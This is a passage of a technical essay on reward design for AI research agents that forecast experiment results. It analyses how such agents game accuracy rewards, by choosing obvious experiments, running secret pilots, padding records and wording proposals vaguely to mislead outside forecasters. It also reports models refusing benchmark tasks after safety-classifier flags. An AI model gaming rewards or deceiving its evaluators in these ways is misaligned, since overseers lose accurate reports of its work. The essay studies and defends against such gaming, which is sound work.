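The idea of comparing a prediction with what others would expect predates forecasting platforms. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that a successful prediction supports a hypothesis only if the test was severe, meaning the result would have been unlikely without the hypothesis. One of his measures of severity divides the probability of the result, given the hypothesis and background knowledge, by its probability given background knowledge alone.

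Severity is p/r if the agent's belief p is used as the first probability and the reference's forecast r as the second. When the event occurs, the agent's gain in the logarithmic score is the logarithm of this ratio. The ratio is 1 for the known result, 1.6 for the informed question and 1.98 for the secret pilot. On Popper's view, though, a result that someone has already observed is part of background knowledge, so running the pilot again is hardly a test. It looks severe only because the reference lacks part of that knowledge.

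The same ratio can set the payout of a bet. The agent stakes 1 unit and receives q/r if the event occurs and (1 − q)/(1 − r) if it doesn't. If the reference's forecast is correct, the agent gets back 1 unit on average, whatever it reports. On the informed question, an honest agent receives 1.60 or 0.40, which averages 1.36. The reward should be the logarithm of the payout, because an agent that maximised its average payout would claim certainty. Reporting 1 pays 2 or nothing, which averages 1.6.

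*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) studies contracts built on this principle. In its main example, a drug company pays a fee to run a trial, and a regulator grants it a reward that depends on the data. The regulator wants a contract under which a company with an ineffective drug can't expect to profit. Bates and colleagues had shown that such a contract must pay the fee multiplied by an e-value, a statistic that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the drug doesn't work. The payout of the agent's bet is also an e-value, for the hypothesis that the reference is right.

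Chugg and colleagues extend the guarantee to trials that the company can stop whenever it likes. A research agent might likewise stop after a lucky streak. If the agent reinvests its whole stake each time and the reference's forecasts are correct, the chance that the stake ever grows twentyfold is at most 1 in 20, whenever the agent stops.

A laboratory could use this as an alarm. An agent that honestly forecasts experiments like the informed question would typically need about 16 of them for its stake to grow twentyfold, while five successful secret pilots would be enough. Reaching that level shows only that the agent probably has information that the reference forecaster lacks, so somebody would still have to search the agent's logs for a pilot.

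## Scaling the reward by prior uncertainty

When a reference forecaster agrees with the agent about the open question, the difference reward pays nothing, although nobody knows the answer. Another remedy keeps the ordinary accuracy reward and multiplies it by an uncertainty weight, which is larger when outsiders are less sure of the result. A convenient choice is

w = 4r(1 − r),

where r is the outside prior. The product r(1 − r) is the Brier loss that outsiders expect from their own forecast, and the 4 makes the largest possible weight equal to 1. The weight is 1 when r is 0.5, 0.64 when r is 0.8, 0.19 when r is 0.95 and 0.04 when r is 0.99.

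| Experiment | Outside prior r | Weight w | Brier reward | Weighted reward | Worth V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known result | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Coin toss | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Informed question | 0.5 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1 |
| Secret pilot | 0.5 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Open question | 0.6 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 1 |

The known result drops from joint first place to last. The secret pilot still earns the most. The coin toss, which had earned slightly less than the open question, now earns more.

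In the simplified model of training, 100 updates with this reward lower the chance of choosing a worthwhile experiment from 40% to 21%, much as the difference reward did, and raise the chance of choosing the secret pilot to 72%. If the laboratory can rule out secret pilots, the chance of choosing a worthwhile experiment instead rises from 50% to 77%. The whole gain comes from the informed question, whose chance of being chosen rises from 25% to 58%. The chance of choosing the open question falls from 25% to 19%, below the 23% chance of choosing the coin toss.

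The weight also removes most of the gain from padding a record with easy forecasts. In the earlier example, forty forecasts at 0.99 added 39.6 to the agent's total reward. If outsiders agree with all of the agent's forecasts, the weight reduces that to 1.6, while the ten real forecasts at 0.7 add 6.6. The agent could still pad its record by forecasting forty coin tosses, which would add 30.

### Keeping the score proper

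Multiplying a proper score by a positive number doesn't change which forecast is best, as long as the number doesn't depend on the agent's forecast or the outcome.

Suppose the laboratory used the agent's own forecast q in the weight, as 4q(1 − q), instead of asking outsiders. An honest forecast of 0.99 on the known result would earn 0.04. A forecast of 0.61 would earn 0.80, more than any forecast on the open question could earn. The agent would learn to choose obvious experiments and pretend to be unsure about them.

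A weight that depends on the outcome causes a different distortion. If the weight is w₁ when the event occurs and w₀ when it doesn't, the agent's best forecast is

q = pw₁ ÷ (pw₁ + (1 − p)w₀).

A laboratory that liked positive findings might double the reward whenever the event occurred. The agent would then report a probability of 0.75 on the open question, although it believes 0.6. The ratio skill score fails in the same way because it divides by a reference loss that depends on the outcome.

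*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows how badly such weights can mislead. In one simulation, adding 2.5 to every sensible forecast raised the mean squared error from 0.67 to 6.96. But on the largest 5% of outcomes, the biased forecasts had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12. When people judge forecasters only after disasters, always predicting disaster becomes a good strategy. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) warns that selecting cases by their forecasts also encourages hedging.

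It is safe to select or weight questions by information that comes with them. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), a benchmark of forecasts about simulated worlds, makes this distinction when explaining how it chose its questions. A prior set by outsiders is also safe if they settle it before seeing the agent's forecast.

When the agent forecasts a number instead of a single event, the weight can also go inside the score. Lerch and colleagues describe a proper score that adds up the Brier losses at every possible threshold, each multiplied by a weight fixed in advance. A laboratory could base those weights on the outsiders' uncertainty at each threshold. The agent could then no longer gain by registering "at least −3 points" instead of "at least 1.5", because the score would cover both.

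### The zero point

An ordinary accuracy reward ranks experiments the same way whether it equals 1 minus the Brier loss or the negative of the loss. Multiplying the score by a weight w makes the two versions differ by w, which varies between experiments, so they can produce different rankings.

The table compares three versions. The last one pays nothing for the coin toss, because 0.25 is the loss from forecasting 0.5.

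| Experiment | w × (1 − loss) | −w × loss | w × (0.25 − loss) | Worth V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known result | 0.04 | −0.0004 | 0.0095 | 0 |
| Coin toss | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Informed question | 0.84 | −0.16 | 0.09 | 1 |
| Secret pilot | 0.99 | −0.01 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Open question | 0.73 | −0.23 | 0.0096 | 1 |

Applying the weight to a penalty makes the original problem worse. The known result already had a tiny loss, and the weight shrinks it to almost nothing, while the open question keeps nearly its full loss. Programmers often weight training losses, and one who did so with this weight would make obvious experiments the best choice.

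The third version gives almost the same reward for the known result and the open question. When the agent and the outsiders agree, the reward is highest for events with a probability of about 0.85 or 0.15. More generally, if the reward is w times (c minus the loss), it is highest for events somewhere between certainty and a coin toss when c is between 0 and 0.5, and for coin tosses when c is larger. Setting c to 0.48 gives the open question a slightly higher reward than a coin toss, 0.2304 against 0.2300, but a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time would get exactly the same reward as the open question. Because the weight depends only on a probability, changing c can't make it distinguish an important uncertain event from a trivial one.

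### The noisy TV problem

Researchers ran into the coin-toss problem decades ago, when they tried to build curious agents in reinforcement learning. A curious agent gets a bonus for observing things it didn't predict, which encourages it to explore. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), Jürgen Schmidhuber's original 1991 version used the prediction error as the bonus. An agent rewarded this way can watch television static forever, because it will never learn to predict the next picture.

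*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested this thought experiment by putting a television in a simulated maze and giving the agents an action that changed the channel. The agents learned to reach the goal far more slowly, although some still got there consistently after long enough training. The study adds that even without true randomness, a world can look just as unpredictable to an agent with a poor learning algorithm or a partial view of its surroundings. Outside forecasters can be limited in similar ways, so a prior of 0.5 may mean only that they couldn't follow the proposal.

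The usual diagnosis distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance and can be reduced with more data, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise and remains however much data is collected. The weight w counts both equally.

One way to separate them is to reward learning progress, the reduction in prediction error over time. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) uses one network to predict what the agent will observe next and a second to estimate what the first network's error would have been before its latest update. The bonus is that estimate minus the current error. Static produces large errors both before and after the update, so the agent gets almost no bonus for observing it.

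One experiment tested this on images of handwritten digits. A picture of a 0 was always followed by the same picture, and a picture of a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. The learning-progress bonus fell to zero for both after about 150 training steps. The bonus from a rival method designed to resist noise took about 400 steps and was higher for the random pictures for a while. Another method's bonus remained higher for the random pictures throughout.

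Avoiding noise can make an agent explore less when there is no noise. In a simple driving task, the learning-progress agent visited 77% of the possible states, while the best rival visited 91%. Hou and colleagues then added an action that replaced the agent's view with random numbers. The learning-progress agent's coverage fell to 67%, and the rivals' coverage fell to between 13% and 61%. With only five runs per method, its lead over the best rival could be chance, but the largest drops among the other rivals probably aren't.

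The laboratory could reward a research agent for how much a result improves an outside forecaster's predictions of similar experiments. Comparing a hundred pairs of random seeds would leave the forecaster's expected loss on the next pair at 0.25, so these coin tosses would earn nothing. However, one result usually changes the forecaster's predictions very little, and the laboratory would need a supply of similar experiments to measure the change.

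Expected information gain tries to make the same separation before the experiment runs. It is the average amount by which the result should change beliefs about some underlying fact. Suppose outsiders give a 50% chance that a data filter really helps, and the registered event has a 90% chance of occurring if it does and a 10% chance if it doesn't. The outside prior is 0.5, as it is for the coin toss, so both have a weight of 1. But the uncertainty r(1 − r) of 0.25 splits into two parts:

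0.25 = 0.09 (noise) + 0.16 (ignorance).

The 0.09 would remain even if outsiders knew whether the filter helped. For the coin toss, all of the 0.25 is noise. A weight equal to four times the part due to ignorance would be 0.64 for the filter and 0 for the coin toss. The expected information gain is 0.53 bits for the filter and 0 for the coin toss.

This corrects the ranking, but outsiders must supply three probabilities instead of one. Someone must also choose the underlying fact. If the fact is "which of these two seeds is better", the coin toss provides a full bit of information, the most that any yes-or-no result can. The calculation is harder when the beliefs are about a model's many parameters, and Hou and colleagues describe the existing methods as computationally demanding and hard to scale.

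### The penalty on bold forecasts

The weight also reduces the reward for being right when everyone else is wrong. If outsiders give an event a 5% chance and the agent correctly gives it 95%, the unweighted difference reward is (0.95 − 0.05)² = 0.81. The weight is 0.19, so the weighted difference reward is 0.15. The weighted accuracy reward is 0.18, about a quarter of its value for a coin toss.

This happens because r(1 − r) measures how wrong outsiders expect to be. They think they know the answer, so they see little value in running the experiment. But if the agent is right, the result will surprise them more than a coin toss would. An event they gave a 5% chance carries 4.3 bits of surprise, compared with 1 bit for an event at 50%.

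Philosophers of science have long valued such predictions. van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, argue that a test can be expected to provide more evidence when the hypothesis makes risky, specific predictions. Their main example is the solar eclipse of 1919, when Einstein's and Newton's theories made sharply different predictions about how far the sun would bend starlight. A physicist confident in Newton might have given Einstein's figure a low prior, and under w that would have been a reason to reward the test less.

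*(Dis)confirming theories of consciousness and their predictions* calls a prediction bold when it departs from consensus and also singles out one theory from its competitors. A large gap between p and r reflects only part of what makes a bold prediction valuable, because an agent might be right about an unlikely event without having any theory that the result would support.

To avoid penalizing bold forecasts, the laboratory could use a flatter weight, giving full weight to every event with an outside prior r between 2% and 98% and none to the rest. But then an event that everyone gives a 97% chance would earn an accuracy reward of 0.97, and the agent would choose events just inside the limit. A weight based only on r can't solve this, because it is the same whether the agent agrees or disagrees with the outsiders.

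The penalty has some merit when the laboratory uses the difference reward, because it limits what an agent can gain by misleading its reference forecaster. The weight lowers the maximum gain per experiment from almost 1 to about 0.42, which the agent gets by registering an event that is sure to occur and persuading the forecaster to give it a 25% chance. A laboratory that trusts its outsiders might drop the weight to encourage bolder work.

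### Meehl's corroboration index

In 1990, the psychologist Paul Meehl proposed judging a scientific theory's record by multiplying the accuracy of its predictions by their riskiness. Nalborczyk, in *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science*, retells Meehl's example of a theory about the weather. Nobody is impressed if the theory predicts rain sometime next April. People take more notice if it names the five days when it rains, and more still if it gives the number of millimetres for each day.

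Witte, Stanciu and Zenker (2022), in *Predicted as observed?*, set out the formula:

corroboration = closeness × intolerance = (1 − D/S) × (1 − I/S).

Here S is the *Spielraum*, the range of results that people would consider plausible whether or not the theory is true. I is the width of the range that the theory allows, and D is the distance by which the result missed that range, or zero if it fell inside. A theory that predicts only a direction typically allows half of the *Spielraum*, so it can score at most 0.5.

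The index applies to the earlier example of a new method that might raise accuracy. Suppose any change from −10 to +10 points is plausible, and the measured rise is 2 points.

| Prediction | Closeness | Intolerance | Corroboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise of at least −3 points | 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Rise of at least 1.5 points | 1 | 0.575 | 0.575 |
| Rise of at least 8 points | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.63 |

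The lax threshold scores low, as it should, but the only wrong prediction scores highest. Meehl wanted near misses to count because almost every theory is false in some detail, and a good one should still come close. An agent trained on this index would learn to register "at least 8" while expecting a rise of 2. The index doesn't use a stated probability, so it can't be a proper scoring rule.

Its measure of risk also differs from w. If every value in the *Spielraum* is equally likely, I/S is the prior probability of the prediction, and intolerance is 1 − r. The boldest forecasts then count most. A prior of 5% gives an intolerance of 0.95, compared with a weight of 0.19, while a prior of 50%, where w is largest, gives only 0.5. Meehl (1967), in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics*, had complained about predictions with a prior near 50%. In most psychological research, better-powered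 studies push the prior probability of a significant difference in the predicted direction towards one half, so finding one corroborates the theory very weakly.

Making w symmetric penalizes bold forecasts, but it keeps the agent from earning a high reward by predicting that an absurd event won't happen. A weight of 1 − r would allow this, although the score would stay proper because r is fixed in advance. The agent could register a rise of 50 points, forecast that it won't happen, and earn 0.98 with p and r both at 0.01. Meehl's index would give almost nothing for that forecast, because it allows nearly the whole *Spielraum*. To copy the index, the weight would have to depend on which way the agent forecast, and the score would no longer be proper.

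According to *Appraising and Amending Theories* (2025), a set of reading notes on the 1990 paper, Meehl called the index rough and tentative. Critics found it too complex, but Witte and colleagues side with Meehl's reply that psychology needs some formal measure. Deciding the *Spielraum* may be the hardest part. Nalborczyk notes that its limits can come from the definition of a scale, from physical facts or from background knowledge. On a test scored from 0 to 100, predicting a result between 70 and 72 looks very risky, but it carries no risk if everybody already knows the result will fall there.

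### Who supplies the prior

The agent can't supply the prior itself, because it could give a known result the full weight just by calling it fifty-fifty.

Of the alternatives, a separate language model needs the fewest resources. For AutoDiscovery, Agarwal and colleagues turn the model's repeated answers about a hypothesis into a probability distribution, starting from one in which every probability is equally likely. If k of n answers are "true", the average of that distribution is (k + 1)/(n + 2). This works well only with many answers. If all ten answers are "true", the estimate is 0.92 and the weight is 0.31, so an obvious experiment keeps almost a third of its reward. With a hundred unanimous answers, the weight falls to 0.04.

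A model's beliefs may also be uncertain where a specialist's aren't. Agarwal and colleagues asked human experts about results that had surprised their model, and 67% of those results surprised the experts too. The other third suggests how often a weight based on a model's beliefs might give too much reward, although AutoDiscovery counted a result as a surprise only when it changed what the model believed, which is a narrower test than being uncertain beforehand.

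Using several outsiders is safer than using one, but it matters how the laboratory combines their forecasts. If nine give the known result a probability of 0.99 and a confused tenth gives it 0.5, the average is 0.94, which raises the weight from 0.04 to 0.22. The median stays at 0.99, so using it would keep the weight at 0.04.

The reward could be scaled by how much outsiders disagree instead of by their average uncertainty. Rogers (2022), in *A self-governing, self-regulating system for assessing scientific predictive power*, proposes a database in which scientists pose questions and other experts forecast the answers. The person who posed a question earns points only if the forecasts differ beforehand and the experts then agree about the outcome. If two experts both forecast 90%, nobody earns anything. Rogers included this rule partly to stop groups from inflating their records with easy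 but irrelevant questions.

The rule would also eliminate the reward for coin tosses, since all informed forecasters give them 0.5. But it would give no reward for the open question if every expert said 0.6, even though shared ignorance is often a good reason to run an experiment. Rewarding disagreement can also favor noise, because imperfect forecasters can disagree about it. In Hou and colleagues' driving task, the rival method that explored 91% of the states rewarded disagreement among several models, and its coverage fell to 61% when noise was available.

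The agent will gain by making its proposals look doubtful, whoever supplies the prior. If vague wording lowers the outsiders' probability for the known result from 0.99 to 0.5, the agent's reward rises from 0.04 to 0.99. The defences against misleading a reference forecaster apply here too, and they matter more, because the agent would earn only 0.24 from the same wording under the difference reward.

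## Forecasting experiments that someone else assigns

An agent can't gain by picking easy experiments if someone else does the picking. Under this remedy, an outsider draws up a set of experiments and the agent must forecast all of them. Its expected average loss is

average of (q − p)² + average of p(1 − p).

The agent can no longer reduce the second average by swapping a hard experiment for an easy one, but it can still do so by learning more about the experiments, which is what a laboratory wants.

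If the laboratory assigns all five example experiments and prevents the agent from running any of them in advance, the agent's belief about the minor question behind the secret pilot is 0.5. Its average loss is 0.182 if it forecasts honestly, compared with 0.200 if it merely copies the outsider's forecasts. The difference comes entirely from the informed question, where thinking improves the agent's forecast.

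The known result and the coin toss add nothing to that difference, so an agent would learn very little from a set full of them. Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Science Prediction Universe*, tried to keep both out of a benchmark they built from laboratory studies in chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine. Their experts avoided series in which the result simply rises or falls with one setting, such as a concentration, because a model could score well by extending the trend. They also avoided groups of results so close together that their order probably reflected measurement error.

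Assigning the experiments doesn't stop an agent with spare computing power from secretly running them before forecasting their results. To prevent this, the laboratory has to collect the forecasts before the agent can run the experiments, or use experiments that the agent has no means of running.

### Ways to assign experiments

Assigning finished experiments whose results the agent can't have seen takes the fewest resources, because nobody has to run anything new. An outsider writes a registered event for each experiment and withholds the result, the agent forecasts every event, and a program scores the forecasts immediately. The experiments can come from recent papers, but unpublished work is safer. Tu and colleagues use both, with 100 public tasks from recent papers and 16 private ones from unpublished experiments.

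The experiments can also come from other agents' proposals, which the laboratory may be running anyway. Kanke's study collected forecasts of this kind but did not train on them. Training on them must reward only the forecaster for accuracy. If the proposer and the forecaster are copies of one model and training rewards both for an accurate forecast, the model can again earn reward by proposing experiments whose results are easy to predict.

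The agent could also keep proposing its own experiments while an outsider writes the registered event. The agent then couldn't register "at least −3 points" when it expects a rise of 2. Suppose the outsider always sets the threshold at the value it thinks the result is equally likely to pass or miss. The outside prior is then 0.5 for every experiment, so the ordinary Brier reward ranks experiments just as the difference reward would with the outsider as the reference forecaster. Obvious experiments lose their advantage, but the agent can still gain by running secret pilots or looking for results that the outsider misjudges. Some experiments also have no such threshold. For example, rerunning a program with the same seed usually changes the result by exactly zero. The thresholds may also test differences that matter little, since few people need to know whether fine-tuning lowers a model's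 loss by 0.31 or only by 0.30.

### Making the agent answer everything

Assigning a set of experiments does little to prevent gaming if the agent can skip the hard ones. The Good Judgment Project, which recruited volunteers to forecast world events, took part in a tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency. *Compromising improves forecasting* reports that the agency released the questions itself, and *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021) reports that every competing research group worked on the same set. No group could improve its score by choosing easier questions.

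The project's own members could choose which questions to answer, however, so the project gave anyone who skipped a question the median score of the members who answered it. *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* describes a similar rule, under which a participant received the median score for each day before their first forecast on a question.

This default removes the reason to avoid hard questions. If the median forecast is m and an agent correctly believes the probability is p, skipping has an expected loss of (m − p)² + p(1 − p), while an honest answer has an expected loss of p(1 − p). The agent therefore never gains by skipping, however uncertain the event. But an agent that knows it forecasts worse than the group should skip, and one that skips every question gets a respectable record without making any forecasts. A forum post that Sempere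 co-wrote recommends either this default or compulsory forecasts on every question, and notes that the default doesn't reward people who forecast early.

A research agent working alone has no group median to use, but a fixed default loss of 0.25 would work, because an honest forecast never has a higher expected loss than that. A much harsher default causes problems. Tu and colleagues scored agents by rank correlation, on which a perfect ranking gets 1 and random rankings average 0, and their grader gave −1 for a missing answer. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 refused 56% and 69% of the public tasks, because a safety classifier flagged possible biological risks. These two models ranked last of thirteen configurations when refusals were counted, at −0.33 and −0.54, but Opus 5.5 ranked first, at 0.48, when they were excluded. An agent trained with such a harsh default would learn never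 to decline, even when declining is right.

### Partial assignment

Drawing experiments at random from the agent's own list doesn't stop the agent from choosing predictable ones. If the agent lists ten experiments and the laboratory draws two to run and score, the agent's expected reward is the average over all ten. Replacing one open question with a known result raises that average by 0.023, and a list of ten known results earns 0.99, as much as if the agent had picked the two itself. Random drawing does stop an agent from registering many experiments and reporting only the successes. Letting an outsider pick the best experiments from the list doesn't help much either, since the agent can offer a list with no good ones.

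A laboratory might want the agent's own experiments to count toward the reward so that the agent forecasts them carefully. If they determine a share *a* of the reward and the assigned set determines the rest, swapping the open question for the known result gains 0.23*a*, or 0.023 when the share is 10%. In the simplified model of training, a share that small delays the gaming but doesn't prevent it. The chance of choosing a worthwhile experiment falls from 40% to 37% after 100 updates and to 13% after 1,000, the same level that the full accuracy reward produces after 100 updates.

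Even the delay may disappear in versions of GRPO that divide advantages by the spread of rewards. If the agent's own experiments and the assigned ones come from separate prompts, multiplying the rewards for its own experiments by 0.1 also shrinks their spread to a tenth, so the division cancels the reduction. The laboratory would instead have to make prompts for the agent's own experiments rarer.

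### How well models forecast assigned experiments

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could tell which of two competing research ideas had done better on most of the benchmarks used. The ideas came from conference papers, and one pair might be two methods for getting around a model's safety training. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool for finding earlier papers. It chose correctly on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, which Wen and colleagues regard as guessing. But they asked about each pair twice, in both orders, and counted it as correct only if both answers were right. Random answers would have scored 25%, so the untuned model was probably doing a little better than guessing.

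In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts about programs that research agents had written. They collected 1,000 pairs from earlier runs, each with two variations on the same starting program, and asked forecasters which would lead to the better result after further work. They discarded near-ties. Some forecasters could only reason about the code and the scores of earlier programs, while others could also run small pilots.

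Ren, Guo and colleagues (2026) generated all the experiments in *ArchitectureIQ* by machine. Each of the 500 questions describes an artificial dataset and three ways to train a small network on it. A program had already tried all three with ten random seeds and kept only the questions where the same one performed best every time. Ten machine-learning researchers each answered 50 of the questions.

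| Assigned set | Guessing | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, 45 pairs of language-processing ideas | 50% | 49% | 64% |
| Foster and colleagues, reasoning only | 50% | not tested | 65–69% |
| Foster and colleagues, with pilots | 50% | not tested | 79–84% |
| *ArchitectureIQ*, three-way choices | 33% | 51% on average, 66% at best | about 76% |

The human figure in the top row is based on the majority vote of five experts on each pair. The model leads by seven pairs out of 45, so luck may explain part of the lead.

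Pilot experiments helped much more than any amount of reasoning. Five minutes of pilots raised accuracy to 79%, and four hours raised it to 84%. These pilots were open and allowed, but an agent might gain a similar amount by running the same tests in secret.

The results of natural science experiments are harder to forecast. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 to predict the results of 405 recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The models were right 14–26% of the time and human experts about 20%, but the experts were better at judging which results they could predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on the experiments they considered least predictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed at about 20% however predictable they rated the experiment. An agent needs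 this judgement to pick out predictable experiments in unfamiliar fields, so one that judges predictability poorly would have to stick to experiments whose results it already knows.

The newer models that Tu and colleagues tested did better than chance, but their averages on the public tasks ranged only from 0.23 to 0.48. Scores depended far more on the task than on the model. All thirteen configurations scored between 0.89 and 0.95 when ranking ten battery electrolytes by how well they conduct ions. When ranking eight similar electrolytes by the range of voltages they tolerate, the twelve that gave a usable answer scored between −0.55 and 0.07. An agent free to choose could outscore every rival that had to do both tasks by picking only the first.

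None of these benchmarks grades stated probabilities with a proper score. Most grade a choice or a ranking, though SciPredict also grades written answers and numerical predictions. Foster and colleagues compared programs because they found language models unreliable at predicting the numbers themselves. A laboratory can turn any of the pairs into a registered event ("the newer idea wins") and ask for a forecast, but a model that chooses accurately may still give poor probabilities.

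### Writing the questions automatically

Training needs many more questions than experts can write by hand. Curating SciPredict took 7,380 hours of expert time and cost $336,000, or about $830 per question.

Bosse and colleagues automated the writing and resolving of forecasting questions about world events. Language-model agents with web access turned 2,500 texts, mostly news articles, into 14,073 draft questions. Other agents checked each one for quality, ambiguity and whether a machine could later find the answer. Keeping only questions with top marks on every check and removing duplicates left 1,499. Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 96% of these were sound and that their system resolved about 95% correctly. Expert forecasters who reviewed a sample of the remaining questions still rejected 17% as trivial or uninteresting and another 8% as flawed.

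Automatic questions also have patterns that a forecaster can learn. Only 29% of the events occurred, so forecasting 0.29 every time would have given a loss of about 0.21, compared with 0.134 for the best model. When the question was whether a large institution would, within three months, do what it had announced, the answer was almost always no. An agent trained on thousands of such questions might learn this rule and little else.

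The same thing could happen with machine-generated experiments. For ArchitectureIQ, a simple statistical model fitted to 87 features of the questions scored 74%, nearly as high as the best language models. A hand-built decision rule based mostly on learning rates scored 78%, higher than any of them. The language models seem to have used similar rules of thumb. On pairs of questions that differed only in the dataset but had different winners, their accuracy fell to 46–50%, because they usually gave the same answer to both.

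These automatic experiments at least take little compute, since each one trains a tiny network. A program can also read the result directly instead of searching the web for it.

### Leaked answers and biased questions

If the answers already exist, the agent may find them. Paleka and colleagues describe several ways this happens when researchers test forecasters on past events. Search engines that claim to return only old pages often return updated ones. A model may also know about events after its stated training cutoff, so only its release date is a safe limit. Wen and colleagues relied on the stated cutoff for their main test, so some of their 1,585 pairs may have leaked.

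A forecaster can sometimes infer the answer from the question itself. Paleka and colleagues imagine someone asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster who is tested on this question in 2025, and told that all the questions have been settled, can work out that the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Published experiments have a similar problem. Papers usually report that the new method beat the old ones, so an agent that recognises the new method can guess the winner. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found that their model did about equally well whether the newer or the older idea had won.

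Training also creates a leak, because the answer to one question can reveal the answer to another. For example, a March paper may list the results of a method that a January paper introduced. An agent that trains on the March paper first will see the January paper's result before it has to forecast it.

Tu and colleagues took unusual care to prevent leaks. They removed names from the tasks, kept the results in a separate container, logged every web search and told agents to stop if they came across the source study. They also screened the search results for signs of the original papers. Runs where such signs turned up did not score detectably better than the others. The 16 private tasks are the strongest safeguard, because nobody had published their results.

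The question writer can bias a set without leaking anything. Tu and colleagues chose most of their public tasks partly by how well GPT-6 Astra had done on them in pilot runs, so the set's difficulty is tuned to that model. A writer who prefers experiments with surprising results would teach the agent to expect surprises. Training rewards forecasts that match the writer's habits, and a laboratory that always uses the same writer will have trouble noticing the bias.

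### What else assignment costs

Finished experiments are free to reuse, but an agent that has trained on a result knows the answer, so the laboratory needs a steady supply of new ones. Running experiments only to score forecasts means paying for results that nobody needs, which is affordable for experiments as small as those in Kanke's study but not for larger ones. For example, Wen and colleagues used 35 unpublished ideas from an earlier study, in which researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each one.

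Assignment could also waste expertise, since forecasters may do best on subjects they would have chosen themselves. *An IRT forecasting model* assumes that people choose strategically, favouring events they know about or consider easy. But *Effects of Choice Restriction on Accuracy and User Experience* (Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, 2021) found no sign that novices lose accuracy when they cannot choose. In one experiment, 270 people each forecast three questions, which were either assigned to them or picked from a menu of up to 25. Those who were assigned questions said they knew less about the topics, but the size of the menu made no detectable difference to accuracy or to how motivated people said they were. The novices may have been poor judges of which questions suited them, and a trained agent could become a much better judge.

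The main drawback of assigning experiments is that the agent gets no practice at choosing them. Assignment avoids teaching the agent to choose badly, as an accuracy reward on its own experiments would, but it doesn't teach the agent to choose well either. If the agent proposed worthwhile experiments 40% of the time before training, the reward gives it no incentive to raise or lower that rate.

### From assigned experiments to the agent's own

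A laboratory wants good forecasts of the experiments it is considering, and those may differ a lot from the assigned ones. Suppose half of the assigned ideas succeed, and the agent learns that a certain feature multiplies the odds of success by four. It correctly gives ideas with that feature an 80% chance. If one in ten of its own ideas succeeds, the same feature should raise its forecast from 10% to 31%. An agent that still says 80% adds 0.24 to its expected loss, almost as much as it would add by forecasting 50% for a result it already knew.

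Wen and colleagues tested their fine-tuned model on 33 pairs made from the unpublished ideas, about half of which a language model had generated. It chose correctly on 21 pairs, or 64%, compared with 77% on the published ones. Guessing would get at least 21 right about 8% of the time, so the result is encouraging but weak evidence.

Foster and colleagues provide the best evidence that such forecasts help an agent's own work. At each step, their agent wrote 15 candidate programs, and a second copy of the same language model picked one to run. The agent had 24 hours on one GPU for each of 20 tasks. On a scale where 1 matches the best published result, its average score rose from 0.684 with random picks to 0.711 when the picker could only reason, and to 0.729 when it could also run five-minute pilots. Running all 15 candidates and keeping the best gave 0.748, not counting the extra time. In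 single runs, the agent with either kind of picker beat its unaided version only about 59% of the time, and the confidence intervals barely excluded 50%.

In those tests, someone else had set the goal of scoring high on a given task. The picker chose among ways to reach that goal and had no reason to prefer a predictable program. The study therefore shows that forecasting skill is useful once someone has chosen the question, but not whether it helps an agent choose one. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) proposes using small fine-tuned forecasters as reward models for research agents, but acknowledges that it has too few experiments to measure how well they would choose ideas.

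A laboratory could check this itself by having the agent forecast experiments it chooses, without a reward, and comparing its calibration on those with its calibration on the assigned set. Without a reward, the agent has no reason to choose easy experiments, but it also has little reason to forecast carefully.

### Choosing experiments at random

Whoever assigns the experiments needs a way to choose them. In *Against theory-motivated experimentation in science*, Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman used simulations to compare several strategies and found that choosing at random worked best.

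The simulated scientists explored an artificial world of data points with 20 or 100 properties each, grouped into 2, 10 or 30 clusters. A scientist ran an experiment by fixing the value of one property and observing the others. Each scientist's theory was a small neural network trained to compress and reconstruct the data, and better theories had lower reconstruction error. Some scientists picked experiments close to earlier ones that their theory had explained well (confirmation) or badly (falsification). Others looked for points where two theories disagreed or for data unlike anything they had seen, and the rest chose at random.

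Dubova and colleagues measured each theory's error on the data that the scientists had collected and on a fair sample of the whole world. Over about 9,000 simulations, the scientists who chose experiments to confirm their theories had the lowest error on their own data and the highest on the whole world. Those who chose experiments at random had the lowest error on the whole world, although their error on their own data was higher than almost everyone else's. Falsification also did worse than random choice. Starting the scientists with better theories didn't change the order.

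The confirming scientists have the same problem as an agent with an accuracy reward. They collect data that is easy to explain, so their record looks excellent while they learn little. They don't intend to make their task easier, since no one rewards them for a low error, but their strategy still leads them to easy data.

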